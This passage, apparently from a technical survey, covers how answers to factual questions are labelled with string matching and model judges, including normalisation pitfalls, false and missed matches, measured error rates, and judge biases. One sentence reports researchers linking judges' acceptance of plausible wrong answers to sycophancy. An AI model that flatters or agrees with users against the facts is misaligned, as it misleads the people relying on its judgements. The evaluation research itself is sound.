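| No truth value | "No", in reply to why veins appear blue | 0.5 | True |
| Contradiction | Wash chicken before cooking it, but do not wash it | 0.49 | False |
| Sometimes true | If you cross paths with a black cat, it will run away | 0.2 | False |

Fixed scores made the ratings more consistent. For example, two raters might disagree about whether an answer was "true" or "mostly true", but the final label would be the same. About 80% of the answers closely matched the meaning of a reference, so the raters could rely on its source. Another 19% were tautologies, contradictions or nonsense, which no source could settle. The raters had to look for new evidence on only the remaining 1% or so.

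TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that always replied "No comment" would score 100% for truthfulness, so Lin and colleagues rated informativeness separately. A "truthful" label therefore differs from a "correct" label on TriviaQA, where the model has to supply the answer.

Even these references were open to dispute. An outside researcher saw one true and one false reference for each of 100 questions, and disagreed with Lin and colleagues on 7% of them about which was true. A second researcher answered 250 questions with internet access, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of the answers false. They attributed some of these disagreements to the outside researchers' mistakes, estimated the real disagreement at 2–6% of questions, and reworded 43 questions to make them less ambiguous.

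### Should a judge overrule the reference?

Suppose a dataset wrongly gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia and a model answers "Canberra". The judge would probably also answer "Canberra" if given the question. It could reject the model's answer because it differs from the reference, or accept it because it is true.

If the judge follows the reference, every model is judged by the same standard, even if researchers later change the judge. This also stops the judge from overruling a correct reference. A judge trained on much the same text as the answering model may share its misconceptions, and could otherwise prefer a false answer to the correct reference. Lin and colleagues showed in *TruthfulQA* that models repeat popular falsehoods, although the models they tested are now old. A judge's knowledge is also likely to be least reliable on obscure facts, where wrong references are hardest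 to notice.

Researchers usually want to know whether an answer is true, which is a reason to overrule a faulty reference answer. If "Canberra" is labelled "incorrect", a probe is trained on a true answer marked false. Quiz competitions also allow their answer keys to be overruled. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger describe a *Jeopardy!* contestant who answered "endoscope" to a clue about a fibre-optic instrument used by surgeons. The term was more general than the expected answer, but a panel of judges decided that it was also correct. They argue that no list prepared in advance is perfect and that question-answering research needs a similar way to settle disputes.

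Quiz competitions, however, have safeguards that a single model call lacks. In the tournaments Boyd-Graber and Börschinger describe, the parties to a serious dispute agree on a written summary, and independent experts then decide without knowing who is involved. This example supports having a procedure for correcting the answer key more strongly than it supports letting one judge ignore the key.

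Hybrid labelling can also mark two conflicting answers correct. If the reference wrongly gives Australia's capital as "Sydney", the string match accepts "Sydney" and the judge can still accept "Canberra". Only answers that fail the match go to the judge, so letting it overrule references can raise reported accuracy but never lower it.

A judge could flag a faulty reference instead of labelling the answer. After finding faulty references in a very small number of questions, Gekhman and colleagues gave their judge a separate grade for them, WRONG_GOLD ("gold answer" is another term for a reference answer). For a question about someone's spouse, the judge first checked whether the reference was a person. If it was not, the judge gave this grade and stopped. The check would catch a reference that named a city, but not one that named the wrong person.

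Extending the flag to factual errors would again rely on the judge's knowledge. Flagging would still be safer than overruling the reference, especially for training data, because a mistaken flag would only remove a usable question, while a mistaken overruling would add a false label. This holds only if researchers remove a flagged question for every model. If they removed it only for answers that reached the judge, the model that said "Canberra" would lose the question and the one that said "Sydney" would keep its "correct" label. If the judge flags only a few questions, a person can keep them in the dataset by checking them against a source and correcting the references.

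## The string-matching stage

The string match in a hybrid pipeline should be strict, even if that sends more correct answers to the judge, because the judge can correct a missed match but not a false one.

### Normalisation

Before comparing two strings, the program normalises both to remove differences that rarely affect the meaning. Kamalloo and colleagues used a common method, which converts text to lower case and removes punctuation and articles. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, kept hyphens inside words and removed only leading articles. Some programs also remove accents or turn number words into digits. Each step finds some correct matches that would otherwise be missed, but also creates some false ones.

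| Step | A match it saves | A false match it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case | "soviet union" and "Soviet Union" | "WHO" (the health agency) and the "who" in "the man who did it" |
| Remove punctuation | "U.S.S.R." and "USSR" | "35" and "3.5" |
| Remove articles | "The Beatles" and "Beatles" | "Vitamin A" and the first word of "Vitamin C" |
| Remove accents | "Beyoncé" and "Beyonce" | "Pelé" (the footballer) and "Pele" (the Hawaiian volcano goddess) |
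| Convert number words | "seven" and "7" | "1" and the "one" in "no one knows" |

The examples with "who", "Vitamin C" and "no one" cause errors only under substring matching. The vitamin example also requires a program that removes articles anywhere in the answer, not just at the start, so that "Vitamin A" becomes "Vitamin". Removing accents is fairly safe for trivia, because the question usually makes clear whether the answer is Pelé the footballer or Pele the goddess.

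Normalisation makes the same changes to both strings, so identical strings stay identical. Under exact matching it can add matches but never remove one.

No way of handling punctuation works for every string. Deleting the hyphen turns "s-block" into "sblock", which still doesn't match "s block". Kamalloo and colleagues found this mismatch in their data. Replacing punctuation with a space fixes that pair but turns "U.S.S.R." into "u s s r", which doesn't match "ussr".

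### Exact, substring, fuzzy and overlap matching

A substring match can run in either direction. A forward match accepts an answer that contains the reference, and a reverse match accepts an answer that is contained in the reference.

A fuzzy match accepts strings that are similar enough. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) measured similarity with the sequence matcher in Python's standard library, which finds blocks of characters that occur in both strings in the same order. If the blocks contain M characters and the two strings contain T characters in total, the similarity is 2M/T. Cacioli accepted answers that scored at least 0.85.

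Token overlap counts the words that the answer and the reference have in common, regardless of order. Precision is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and the F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference is "William Shakespeare". All six of these invented replies fail an exact match.

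| Reply | Is it right? | Forward substring | Reverse substring | Similarity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was William Shakespeare. | Yes | Yes | No | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Shakespeare | Yes | No | Yes | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| William | No | No | Yes | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| William Shakespere | Yes | No | No | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Shakespeare, William | Yes | No | No | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| William Wordsworth | No | No | No | 0.54 | 0.50 |

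Fuzzy matching works best on misspellings. With a threshold of 0.85, it accepts "William Shakespere" and nothing else in the table. But the same threshold would also accept some wrong answers that are spelled almost like the reference. The similarity is 0.875 between "Austria" and "Australia", and 0.93 between "19 August 1984" and "19 August 1985".

Token overlap gives partial credit, so it needs a threshold before it can produce a label. No threshold can separate the misspelled Shakespeare from Wordsworth, because both score 0.50. Token overlap also ranked systems poorly in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, which compared rankings of 12 systems using Kendall's tau, a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement with the human ranking was 0.23 for exact match, 0.37 for token-overlap F1 and 0.75 for an InstructGPT judge.

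Reverse matching accepts "Shakespeare", but it also accepts "William". It would accept a blank reply too, because an empty string is a substring of every string. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) used matching in both directions to evaluate CorVer, their method for training models to answer factual questions. They scored blank answers as incorrect, and later tested how much the reverse direction had contributed.

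For this check they rescored three versions of Llama-3.2-3B on 35,821 questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, which covers entities of varying popularity. The versions were the original model, one trained with CorVer, and one trained with a rival method, FSPO. The accuracies below are the average of the three datasets' scores.

| Model | Answers accepted only by the reverse match | Two-way accuracy | Forward-only accuracy |
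|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 457 | 37.68% | 36.20% |
| FSPO | 432 | 40.60% | 39.36% |
| CorVer | 132 | 45.98% | 45.67% |

The reverse match alone accounted for at most 1.3% of a model's answers. Removing it did not change the ranking, but CorVer's lead over FSPO grew from 5.38 to 6.31 points. The CorVer answers printed in the paper are full sentences, which rarely fit inside a short reference, and this may explain why CorVer had few reverse matches.

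The researchers did not grade the reverse-only matches separately, so it is unclear how many resembled "Shakespeare" and how many resembled "William". They had a judge score each model's answers to 300 of the questions. The judge's accuracy figures were higher than those from two-way matching by 2.0 points for the original model, 0.3 for FSPO and 2.0 for CorVer. These are net differences, so false and missed matches could have partly cancelled out.

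A hybrid pipeline has little need for reverse matching. If the program uses only forward matching, it sends both "Shakespeare" and "William" to the judge, which is more likely to tell them apart.

### False matches

*HIVE* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, starts with a judge's verdict as the label, which rule-based checks can revise. It also records whether each answer contains the reference, but does not use that as the label because an answer may contain the reference and still be wrong. The following invented answers would all pass a forward substring match.

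| Cause | Question and reference | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Short alias inside a word | Which country bought Alaska in 1867? "United States", with the alias "US" | Russia |
| Number inside a number | Which Apollo crew died in a launch-pad fire? "Apollo 1" | Apollo 13 |
| Name inside a longer name | Conakry is the capital of which country? "Guinea" | Equatorial Guinea |
| Negation | What is the capital of France? "Paris" | Lyon, not Paris |
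| Question repeated | Who was born first, Mozart or Beethoven? "Mozart" | Of Mozart and Beethoven, Beethoven was born first. |
| Several candidates | Who stayed in orbit during the Apollo 11 landing? "Michael Collins" | Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin or Michael Collins |
| Correct name in a false claim | Who wrote *Frankenstein*? "Mary Shelley" | Percy Shelley, who was married to Mary Shelley |

"Russia" passes because its second and third letters are "us". Whole-word matching would reject both "Russia" and "Apollo 13", but it would still accept the other five answers, which contain the reference as a complete word or phrase.

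Negation occurs in real outputs too. Lou and colleagues quote a reply to a question about how many episodes are in season 4 of *The Flash*: "The correct answer should be 23, not 360." A search for "360" would match this reply even though it rejects that number.

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* includes a less clear-cut case. The reference answer to the question of where the greasers live in *The Outsiders* is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". Bing Chat replied that the story takes place in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and that the greasers live on the poorer East Side of town. The annotators marked this correct, although a stricter reader might reject it because it mentions Tulsa only as the setting.

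### Missed matches

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. More than half had the same meaning as a reference in different words. A substring match would recover those that put the reference inside a full sentence, but it would still fail on pairs like these:

| Cause | One wording | Another wording |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Typically, no | not required in all jurisdictions |
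| Fuller name | Lionel Messi | Lionel Andrés Messi |
| Spelling | Muammar Gaddafi | Moammar Qaddafi |
| Word order | Zimbabwe and Zambia | Zambia and Zimbabwe |
| Units | 100 °C | 212 °F |
| Precision | 1524 | the 16th century |
| Translation | Cologne | Köln |
| Grammatical ending | Warszawa | w Warszawie (Polish for "in Warsaw") |

The paraphrase and the 16th-century example come from Kamalloo and colleagues. The two forms of Messi's name come from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. The pair of African countries comes from Simione's *No Dataset Needed for Downstream Knowledge Benchmarking* (2024), where the question was which two countries share Victoria Falls.

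String matching can miss a name when a grammatical ending changes it, mostly in languages other than English. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) used string matching to label whether answers named particular brands. An automated audit of all 3,888 labels flagged only three possible misses caused by word endings, all in Estonian.

More elaborate rules can catch some of these answers by sorting the words, converting units or using regular expressions, which are patterns that match several versions of a string. Kamalloo and colleagues tested regular expressions on CuratedTREC, a 20-year-old dataset whose references are already in that form, and the resulting ranking of systems mostly agreed with the human one. But somebody has to write a pattern for every question. In a hybrid pipeline, better rules, like extra aliases, mainly reduce the number of calls to the judge.

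### Measured error rates

The results in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* contain enough information to calculate how often substring matching accepted correct and incorrect answers. The paper gives each model's accuracy according to people, its accuracy according to string matching, and the share of answers on which the two labels agreed. Let m be the share of all answers that were missed matches and w the share that were false matches. Then

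m − w = human accuracy − string-match accuracy

m + w = 1 − agreement

Human judges marked 89.6% of Bing Chat's TriviaQA answers correct, string matching marked 81.6% correct, and the two agreed on 89.8% of answers. This gives m − w = 8.0% and m + w = 10.2%, so missed matches (m) were 9.1% of the answers and false matches (w) were 1.1%. String matching therefore accepted 80.5/89.6, or 90%, of the correct answers and 1.1/10.4, or 11%, of the incorrect ones. These are the rates s and f in the formulas for hybrid labelling.

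| Model | TriviaQA: correct answers accepted (s) | TriviaQA: incorrect answers accepted (f) | Natural Questions: s | Natural Questions: f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 1% | 77% | 1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 91% | about 0% | 76% | 9% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 91% | 4% | 78% | 1% |
| Bing Chat | 90% | 11% | 80% | 8% |

By the same figures, the gap between string-matched and human-judged accuracy on TriviaQA was 7.4 to 8.1 points for every model, rather than under 5. The share of correct answers that string matching accepted depended mainly on the dataset, while the share of incorrect answers it accepted varied by model. It accepted a high share of Bing Chat's incorrect answers on both datasets, possibly because Bing Chat's replies included extra background, as the one about *The Outsiders* did.

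The values of f are rough because good models give few wrong answers. For example, Bing Chat's 11% on TriviaQA corresponds to about 21 false matches among 202 incorrect answers. The models also date from 2023, and the annotators followed the reference answers even when they contained factual errors.

Simione tested substring matching on trivia questions from a chat-room game. Ten models produced 13,888 answers, and he graded a random 1,000 by hand, judging whether each contained the answer in the key. He set aside 30 as ambiguous. On the other 970, substring matching gave the right label 90.5% of the time (about 92 errors), and a GPT-4 judge did so 98.4% of the time (about 16 errors).

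Both figures would be lower if the ambiguous answers were included, falling to 87.8% and 95.4% if both methods had failed on all 30. The study does not separate false matches from missed ones. GPT-4 also graded every answer, so its score does not show how well it would grade only the answers that string matching leaves unresolved. The comparison is still useful as history, but judges have changed a great deal since 2024.

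Cacioli reports a much higher rate of missed matches. His matcher looked for an exact match with an alias and then tried the fuzzy match described above, but it did not search for substrings. A human check of 1,200 labels found a false-match rate of 1.3% and a missed-match rate of 30.1%. Of the misses, 57% came from incomplete aliases, 32% from long answers, and 11% from similarity scores just below the threshold.

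The paper does not state what these percentages are percentages of, so they are hard to convert into s and f. Suppose the matcher accepted 600 of the 1,200 answers. If both rates are shares of all 1,200, the matcher accepted about 62% of the correct answers. If 30.1% is the share of correct answers that it missed, it accepted 70% of them. If the false-match rate is a share of accepted answers and the missed-match rate is a share of rejected ones, it accepted about 77% of the correct answers.

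The size of the sample is also unclear. Cacioli calls the 1,200 labels a 5% subsample of the study's answers. But three models each answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures (settings that control how random the output is), which makes 168,000 answers, and 5% of those would be 8,400. The 1,200 labels are 5% of 24,000, the number of answers at a single temperature, so the check may have covered only one of the seven.

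Substring matching would have lowered the missed-match rate from 30.1% to about 20.5% if it had accepted every correct answer that was missed because of its length. It would probably also have raised the false-match rate.

Cacioli argues that the misses do not affect comparisons between temperatures, because the same questions produce the same long answers at every temperature. This is doubtful, since he also emphasises that temperature changes the answers. He repeated the analysis with similarity thresholds of 0.80 and 0.90, which changed the AUROC by at most 0.007. But changing the threshold mainly affects near misses, which were 11% of the total, and has little effect on misses caused by missing aliases or long answers.

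### Matching totals do not show matching labels

Lou and colleagues used string matching to test whether a model relied on its own knowledge or on a passage in its prompt. For example, the prompt might state that the capital of France is Lyon and then ask for the capital. Their program searched the first 256 tokens of the output for the model's remembered answer and the answer supplied in the prompt, and labelled the output as containing only the former, only the latter, both or neither.

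To check these labels, the researchers gave 100 outputs from each of four datasets to a judge that could not see the string-matching results. They then compared how often each method assigned each label.

| Dataset | Method | Remembered only | Supplied only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | String match | 57 | 9 | 34 | 0 |
| ParaConflict | Judge | 59 | 10 | 30 | 1 |
| MacNoise | String match | 77 | 5 | 1 | 17 |
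| MacNoise | Judge | 74 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| MemoTrap | String match | 48 | 15 | 32 | 5 |
| MemoTrap | Judge | 50 | 17 | 30 | 3 |
| CounterFact | String match | 53 | 20 | 23 | 4 |
| CounterFact | Judge | 54 | 24 | 18 | 4 |

The researchers take the similar totals as support for string matching, but the totals only give a minimum number of disagreements, which is 4 for ParaConflict, 7 for MacNoise, 4 for MemoTrap and 5 for CounterFact. The true numbers could be much higher, because one output moving from "both" to "neither" can cancel out another moving the other way. The MemoTrap totals are as compatible with 20 disagreements as with 4. In principle, the two methods could even disagree on all 100 outputs, though that is extremely unlikely. Measuring how often the methods agree requires comparing their labels for each output.

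On ParaConflict, 91 of the 100 outputs contained the correct answer, and 34 of those were labelled "both" because they also contained the wrong answer from the prompt. An ordinary substring match that searched only for the correct answer would label all 91 correct. Some of the 34 may well be correct, since a model can mention the wrong answer to reject it. The prompts deliberately supplied a wrong answer, so ordinary trivia questions should produce fewer such outputs.

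### Long answers and reasoning traces

A longer wrong answer is more likely to mention the reference by accident. Suppose each name in a wrong answer has a 1% chance of matching the reference, independently of the others. An answer with ten names then has about a 10% chance of a false match, and an answer with thirty has about a 26% chance. The real risk may grow faster, because the names in an answer tend to be related to the question. For example, a model that wrongly names Percy Shelley as the author of *Frankenstein* is quite likely to also mention Mary Shelley, the correct answer.

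Reasoning traces, the text some models write before their final answer, are worse still. A model may list several candidates in its trace, including the right one, and then choose another. A substring match on the whole trace would accept the answer because the right candidate appears there.

Fan and colleagues avoided this by asking the model to put its reasoning and answer in separate tagged blocks, and matching only the answer. The label therefore doesn't cover errors in the reasoning. In one example, a model correctly answered that Philadelphia last won the Stanley Cup in 1975, but its reasoning gave the wrong date for the deciding game and included an invented governor of Pennsylvania.

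### Remedies and their costs

Every stricter rule sends more answers to the judge, including some correct ones. Suppose a new rule stops the string match from accepting F incorrect and T correct answers. If the judge accepts a share b of those incorrect answers and a share a of those correct ones, the change reduces the number of wrong labels when

F(1 − b) > T(1 − a)

These answers contain the reference string, so the judge should accept nearly all of the correct ones, but it may also accept many of the incorrect ones. If it accepts 99% of the correct answers (a = 0.99) and half of the incorrect ones (b = 0.5), the stricter rule helps as long as it sends fewer than 50 correct answers to the judge for each false match it removes.

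Whole-word matching is the simplest way to avoid matches inside longer words. It stops "Russia" from matching "US", but it misses plurals, such as "kangaroos" when the reference is "kangaroo". It is harder to apply to languages such as Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between words.

Whole-word matching can still produce false matches on short aliases. For example, "Historians tell us it was Russia" matches the alias "US" if case is ignored. A minimum length of three characters would remove that alias, but it would also remove correct answers such as "7" and the band "U2". It is better to keep short references and require an exact match for them.

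Researchers can also ask the model for a short answer, which makes accidental mentions less likely, but models do not always comply. Simione told his models to give only the answer, and one still replied "the answer is ghostbusters 1984". The instruction may also change which answer the model gives, and it cannot be used in a study of long answers.

Extracting the final answer before matching lets the model write at any length, but it only works if the program can find the answer. A missing tag or an output cut off by a token limit can leave nothing to match, and a program that labels such outputs "incorrect" will reject some correct answers. Sending these outputs to the judge in full is safer. Extraction also doesn't help when the final answer is itself long or contains several candidates.

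Extra judge calls are most useful for those answers. Lou and colleagues could detect outputs with two candidates because they knew which wrong answer to look for, but most trivia datasets list only correct answers. A program can instead send an answer to the judge if it contains words such as "not" or "or", or if it has more than a few words besides the reference. These checks will also flag many correct answers, such as "Mozart, not Beethoven", and each one requires a judge call. Answers that repeat the question are easier to handle. Before any model is run, a program can find the questions that contain their own reference, then send every answer to those questions to the judge unless it matches the reference exactly.

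## The model-judge stage

The judge has to accept "The USSR" and reject "China" when neither string matches the reference "Soviet Union". How reliably it does this depends on what researchers show it, which verdicts they allow and which model they use.

### What the judge sees

Giving the judge the reference answer makes the biggest difference, because the judge then only needs to compare two short texts rather than work out the correct answer itself.

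Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested both versions on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to difficult mathematics problems. The true labels came from a rule-based program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions. To measure agreement, they used Scott's π, which Thakur and colleagues had recommended in *Judging the Judges* (2024). Suppose the judge agrees with the true labels on a share P of the answers, and m is the average of the shares that the judge and the true labels mark correct. Then

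C = m² + (1 − m)²

π = (P − C) / (1 − C)

where C is the agreement expected by chance. A π of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters because a judge that accepts everything will agree with the true labels 70% of the time if the model's accuracy is 70%. Its π would be −0.18.

| Judge | Sees the reference? | Scott's π |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | No | 0.72 |
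| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | Yes | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | Yes | 0.97 |

A model almost 400 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3 was a much better judge when it had the reference answer and DeepSeek-V3 did not. Chandak and colleagues cite a similar result from Krumdick and colleagues (2025), who found that small judges with a reference outperformed larger ones without it in business and finance.

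A judge without a reference answer is itself a detector, because it estimates whether an answer is true. Estienne and colleagues used a model this way, asking it whether a proposed answer was correct and taking the probability of the word "True" as a confidence score. If the labels also came from a judge without references, a detector could score well just by making the same mistakes as that judge.

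References are less useful when a question has many correct answers. If the question is "Name a city in Peru" and the reference is "Lima", a judge that only compares the answer with the reference will reject "Cusco", while a judge without the reference would probably accept it. Chandak and colleagues limited their hand-graded data to questions with one correct answer, so their results on that data do not cover such cases.

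Researchers also choose how many reference answers to show the judge. Estienne and colleagues listed all the accepted answers and asked whether the model's answer meant the same as any of them. Gekhman and colleagues had already removed questions with several accepted answers, so they showed only one. A full list helps when the judge would not recognise an alias, but it also includes any faulty aliases. The prompt should make clear that matching one item is enough, or the judge may require the answer to include them all.

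A yes-or-no verdict is easy for a program to read, but it means the judge must label refusals and partial answers as one or the other. Extra grades keep these cases separate. However, the judge may also give these grades to answers it could have marked yes or no, which can leave fewer answers to analyse.

The last choice is whether the judge should reason before giving its verdict. Reasoning can help it recall useful facts, such as that Samuel Clemens was Mark Twain's real name, and gives researchers a written explanation to inspect. It also makes each call slower and more expensive, and is not always necessary. Chandak and colleagues got the π of 0.97 from the small Qwen3 judge with its reasoning mode turned off.

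### A one-line prompt and a four-step procedure

Two of the hybrid pipelines described earlier use very different prompts.

| | Estienne and colleagues | Gekhman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | General trivia | Four types of fact, each with its own version of the prompt |
| Task | Say whether the answer means the same as any reference | Follow four steps to a grade |
| Reasoning | None requested | Written out before the verdict |
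| Verdicts | Yes or no | Correct, incorrect, wrong reference or error |
| Guidance on wording | None | Ignore misspellings, synonyms, abbreviations and hedging if the person is the same |

For questions about spouses, Gekhman and colleagues gave the judge these steps:

1. If the reference is not a person, answer "wrong reference" and stop.
2. If the model's answer is not a person, answer "incorrect" and stop.
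3. If both are the same person, answer "correct" and stop.
4. Check again that both are people and that they are different people. If so, answer "incorrect". Otherwise, answer "error".

Suppose the question is who Umberto I of Italy was married to, and the reference answer is "Margherita of Savoy". "Rome" is labelled incorrect at step 2, and "Queen Margherita" is labelled correct at step 3. The judge should reject "Elena of Montenegro", the name of his daughter-in-law, only at step 4.

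The second check, at step 4, applies only to answers that the judge is about to reject. Answers accepted at step 3 skip it, so the procedure protects more against wrong rejections than against wrong acceptances. All the errors found in the researchers' human check were wrong acceptances, but incorrect answers were also far more common in the data, which gave more opportunities for this kind of error.

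Gekhman and colleagues had first tried simpler prompts. One asked for a grade directly, and another asked the judge to reason without prescribing steps. They found that neither worked well enough in early experiments, but did not publish figures. A simpler prompt might be good enough for TriviaQA, where correct and incorrect answers are much more evenly balanced.

The four-step procedure would also be harder to use on TriviaQA, because the first two steps depend on knowing whether the answer should be a person, a company or something else. A general version could have the judge work this out first, but the judge could make a mistake there too.

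Even with the steps, the judge's final letter sometimes contradicted its reasoning. To catch these contradictions, the researchers checked for "different" before a grade of "correct" and for "refer to the same entity" before a grade of "incorrect".

These checks take little compute but are crude, because a search for "different" also matches "they are not different people". It would be more reliable to have the judge answer yes or no at each step and let the program work out the grade. The judge could still get a step wrong, but it would not give a final letter that could contradict its answers.

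### How well judges agree with people

A program can check many mathematical answers, but not most answers in ordinary language. Chandak and colleagues therefore also graded answers by hand. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. They removed the answer options and had four models answer in free text.

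Two of the researchers independently compared about 800 responses from each test with the references, using web search and calculators where needed. They analysed only the questions that both thought were specific enough and had a single correct answer. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

Judges given the reference answer did much better than judges without it. With the reference, Qwen3-4B agreed with the human grades nearly as often as the two human graders agreed with each other, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models reached the human level. Filtering the questions probably raised agreement, because it removed those most likely to cause disputes, including many in law, psychology and history. The results may not fully apply to trivia, where grading depends more on knowing different names for the same thing.

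*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to label answers to questions about images. The judge received the question, the reference and the answer, but not the image. Three annotators labelled a sample of 200 answers, and GPT-4 matched their consensus on 97% of them.

The 97% agreement is less impressive than it looks. GPT-4 labelled only about 10% of all the answers as hallucinated, so a judge that never reported a hallucination would have agreed with it about 90% of the time. The judge disagreed with people on six of the 200 answers, but we can't tell from the 97% alone whether these were missed hallucinations or false alarms. If the sample had the same share of hallucinations as the full set, about 20 answers were hallucinated, so six misses would be 30% of the hallucinations, while six false alarms would be about 3% of the correct answers. The share in the sample may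 have been different.

Judges do less well when the comparison is more complex. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3.1-70B to judge whether a cited document supported the sentence that cited it. On 100 of these judgements, the model's agreement with human assessors averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Two human assessors reached 0.71 with each other, so the model agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed among themselves. The assessors' disagreements also show that some of the cases were hard to decide.

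Older results are a poor guide to current judges. Chandak and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B Chat, released in July 2023, was a poor judge even with a reference answer, and they argue that grading with a reference became reliable only recently. But Estienne and colleagues used a newer judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and still found many labelling errors, which they considered consistent with the results of *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023).

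### Why the remainder is harder

A judge's published accuracy can overstate its reliability on the remainder, because it includes easy answers that the string match would already have accepted.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. The string match accepts 810 of the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones. Researchers test the judge by having it grade all 1,000 answers and comparing its verdicts with human labels.

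| Answers | Number | Judge agrees | Judge disagrees | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, pass the string match | 810 | 808 | 2 | 99.8% |
| Correct, fail the string match | 90 | 74 | 16 | 82.2% |
| Incorrect, fail the string match | 100 | 88 | 12 | 88.0% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 970 | 30 | 97.0% |
| Remainder only | 190 | 162 | 28 | 85.3% |

Even with 97% agreement on all the answers, the judge would mislabel about one in seven of those it received in the hybrid pipeline. Scott's π falls from 0.84 on all the answers to 0.70 on those left for the judge after string matching.

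Incorrect answers also make up only 10% of all answers but 53% of those left for the judge, so the judge's tendency to accept wrong answers matters much more than you would expect from the overall figure.

A reader can work out the worst case from two numbers. If the judge agrees with people on a share A of all answers, and a share M of answers pass the string match, then its error rate on the remainder is at most

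(1 − A) / (1 − M)

This assumes that every disagreement is in the remainder. With 97% agreement, the limit is 6% if half the answers pass the string match, 16% if 81% pass, and 30% if 90% pass. The same judge may therefore look less reliable in a pipeline with a better string match, because it receives fewer easy answers.

In the data from Estienne and colleagues, wrong answers were much more common among the questions that needed review than in the full set. The researchers counted every answer to the 256 questions that needed no review as correct, so all the errors they found were on the other 199. Qwen3.5-4B got 30% of all the questions wrong but 69% of those 199. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 4% and 10%.

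Agreement is not always lower on the remainder. If most of the remaining answers are obviously wrong, a judge can get a very high score by rejecting them. For questions about manufacturers, the judge used by Gekhman and colleagues had an overall accuracy of 99.8%, but their human check implies that about 11% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A useful test therefore reports the judge's results on the remainder separately for correct and incorrect answers.

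### Biases

Much of the research on judge bias concerns a different task, in which the judge reads two essays or chatbot replies and chooses the better one. There is often no correct answer to compare them with, so the length, style or order of the replies can influence the verdict. These features have less influence when the judge compares a short answer with a reference, and a bias found in one task may be weak or absent in the other.

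Judges can be too lenient towards plausible wrong answers. If the reference is "1975", then "1974" has the right form and is close, but it is wrong. Chandak and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini graded without references, more than 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers. The researchers suggest this may be linked to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. With references, judges gave accuracy figures close to those from human graders, so any remaining leniency had little net effect.

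A large share of a judge's errors can be wrong acceptances even if the judge is not lenient, because it may have many more chances to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. In the data of Gekhman and colleagues, there were about 60 times as many. Leniency can also be deliberate, as when Kogilathota and colleagues used lenient criteria to reduce the number of correct answers that their judge labelled as hallucinations.

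A judge can also be too strict, especially with unfamiliar wording. It may fail to match a singer's birth name to the stage name in the reference if the birth name was not in its training data. Such errors may explain why the hybrid labels of Estienne and colleagues were harsher than the human ones, although faulty references may have caused some of the difference. Gekhman and colleagues found no correct answers among 540 that their judge had rejected, but correct answers were so rare that a sample of this size could easily have missed them.

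Some of a judge's apparent strictness comes from applying different rules from the human annotators. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, annotators accepted numbers within 1% of the reference but rejected answers that were less specific than it. A judge without those instructions might reject "3.15" when the reference is "3.14", or accept "the 16th century" for "1524". Both would count as errors, though either could be reasonable under other rules. The judge and the annotators should therefore have the same instructions.

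The judge may also accept an answer that contradicts the reference if it strongly associates that answer with the question, even when the prompt asks only for a comparison. DeepSeek-V3 improved when given a reference, which suggests that it usually followed the reference. But that test used the dataset's own references, so it doesn't show what a judge does when the reference conflicts with an answer it strongly associates with the question.

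Researchers could test whether a judge follows the reference over its own knowledge by replacing some references with false ones and counting how often the judge still accepts the true answer. They would need to include obscure facts as well as famous ones. A judge that rejects "Canberra" as Australia's capital because the reference says "Sydney" is following instructions, but one that follows a false reference about a little-known singer may not know the answer.

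A judge may also favour its own answers or those of related models. Chandak and colleagues describe this as a significant problem in other kinds of model judging, but saw no sign of it when DeepSeek-V3, Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-4B graded answers against references. Short factual answers may reduce the risk because they have little style for a judge to recognise. Estienne and colleagues used a Gemini judge, and their hybrid labels were still harsher than the human labels on all three Gemini models. This is only weak evidence against favouritism, since the hybrid labels were also harsher than the human ones on the other models.

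Related models may also share misconceptions, which matters most when the judge has no reference answer. Dassen and colleagues used a Llama judge to grade two smaller Llama models. They checked its labels against human labels but did not compare it with a judge from another family, so it is unclear from the agreement figures whether the family connection mattered.

The prompts that Gekhman and colleagues abandoned show that changing the prompt can also affect the verdict, so a good result with one prompt is weak evidence for another, even with the same model. Long answers are also hard to judge because one part may match the reference while another contradicts it. Chandak and colleagues reduced this problem for reasoning models by having them mark their final answer and grading only that part.

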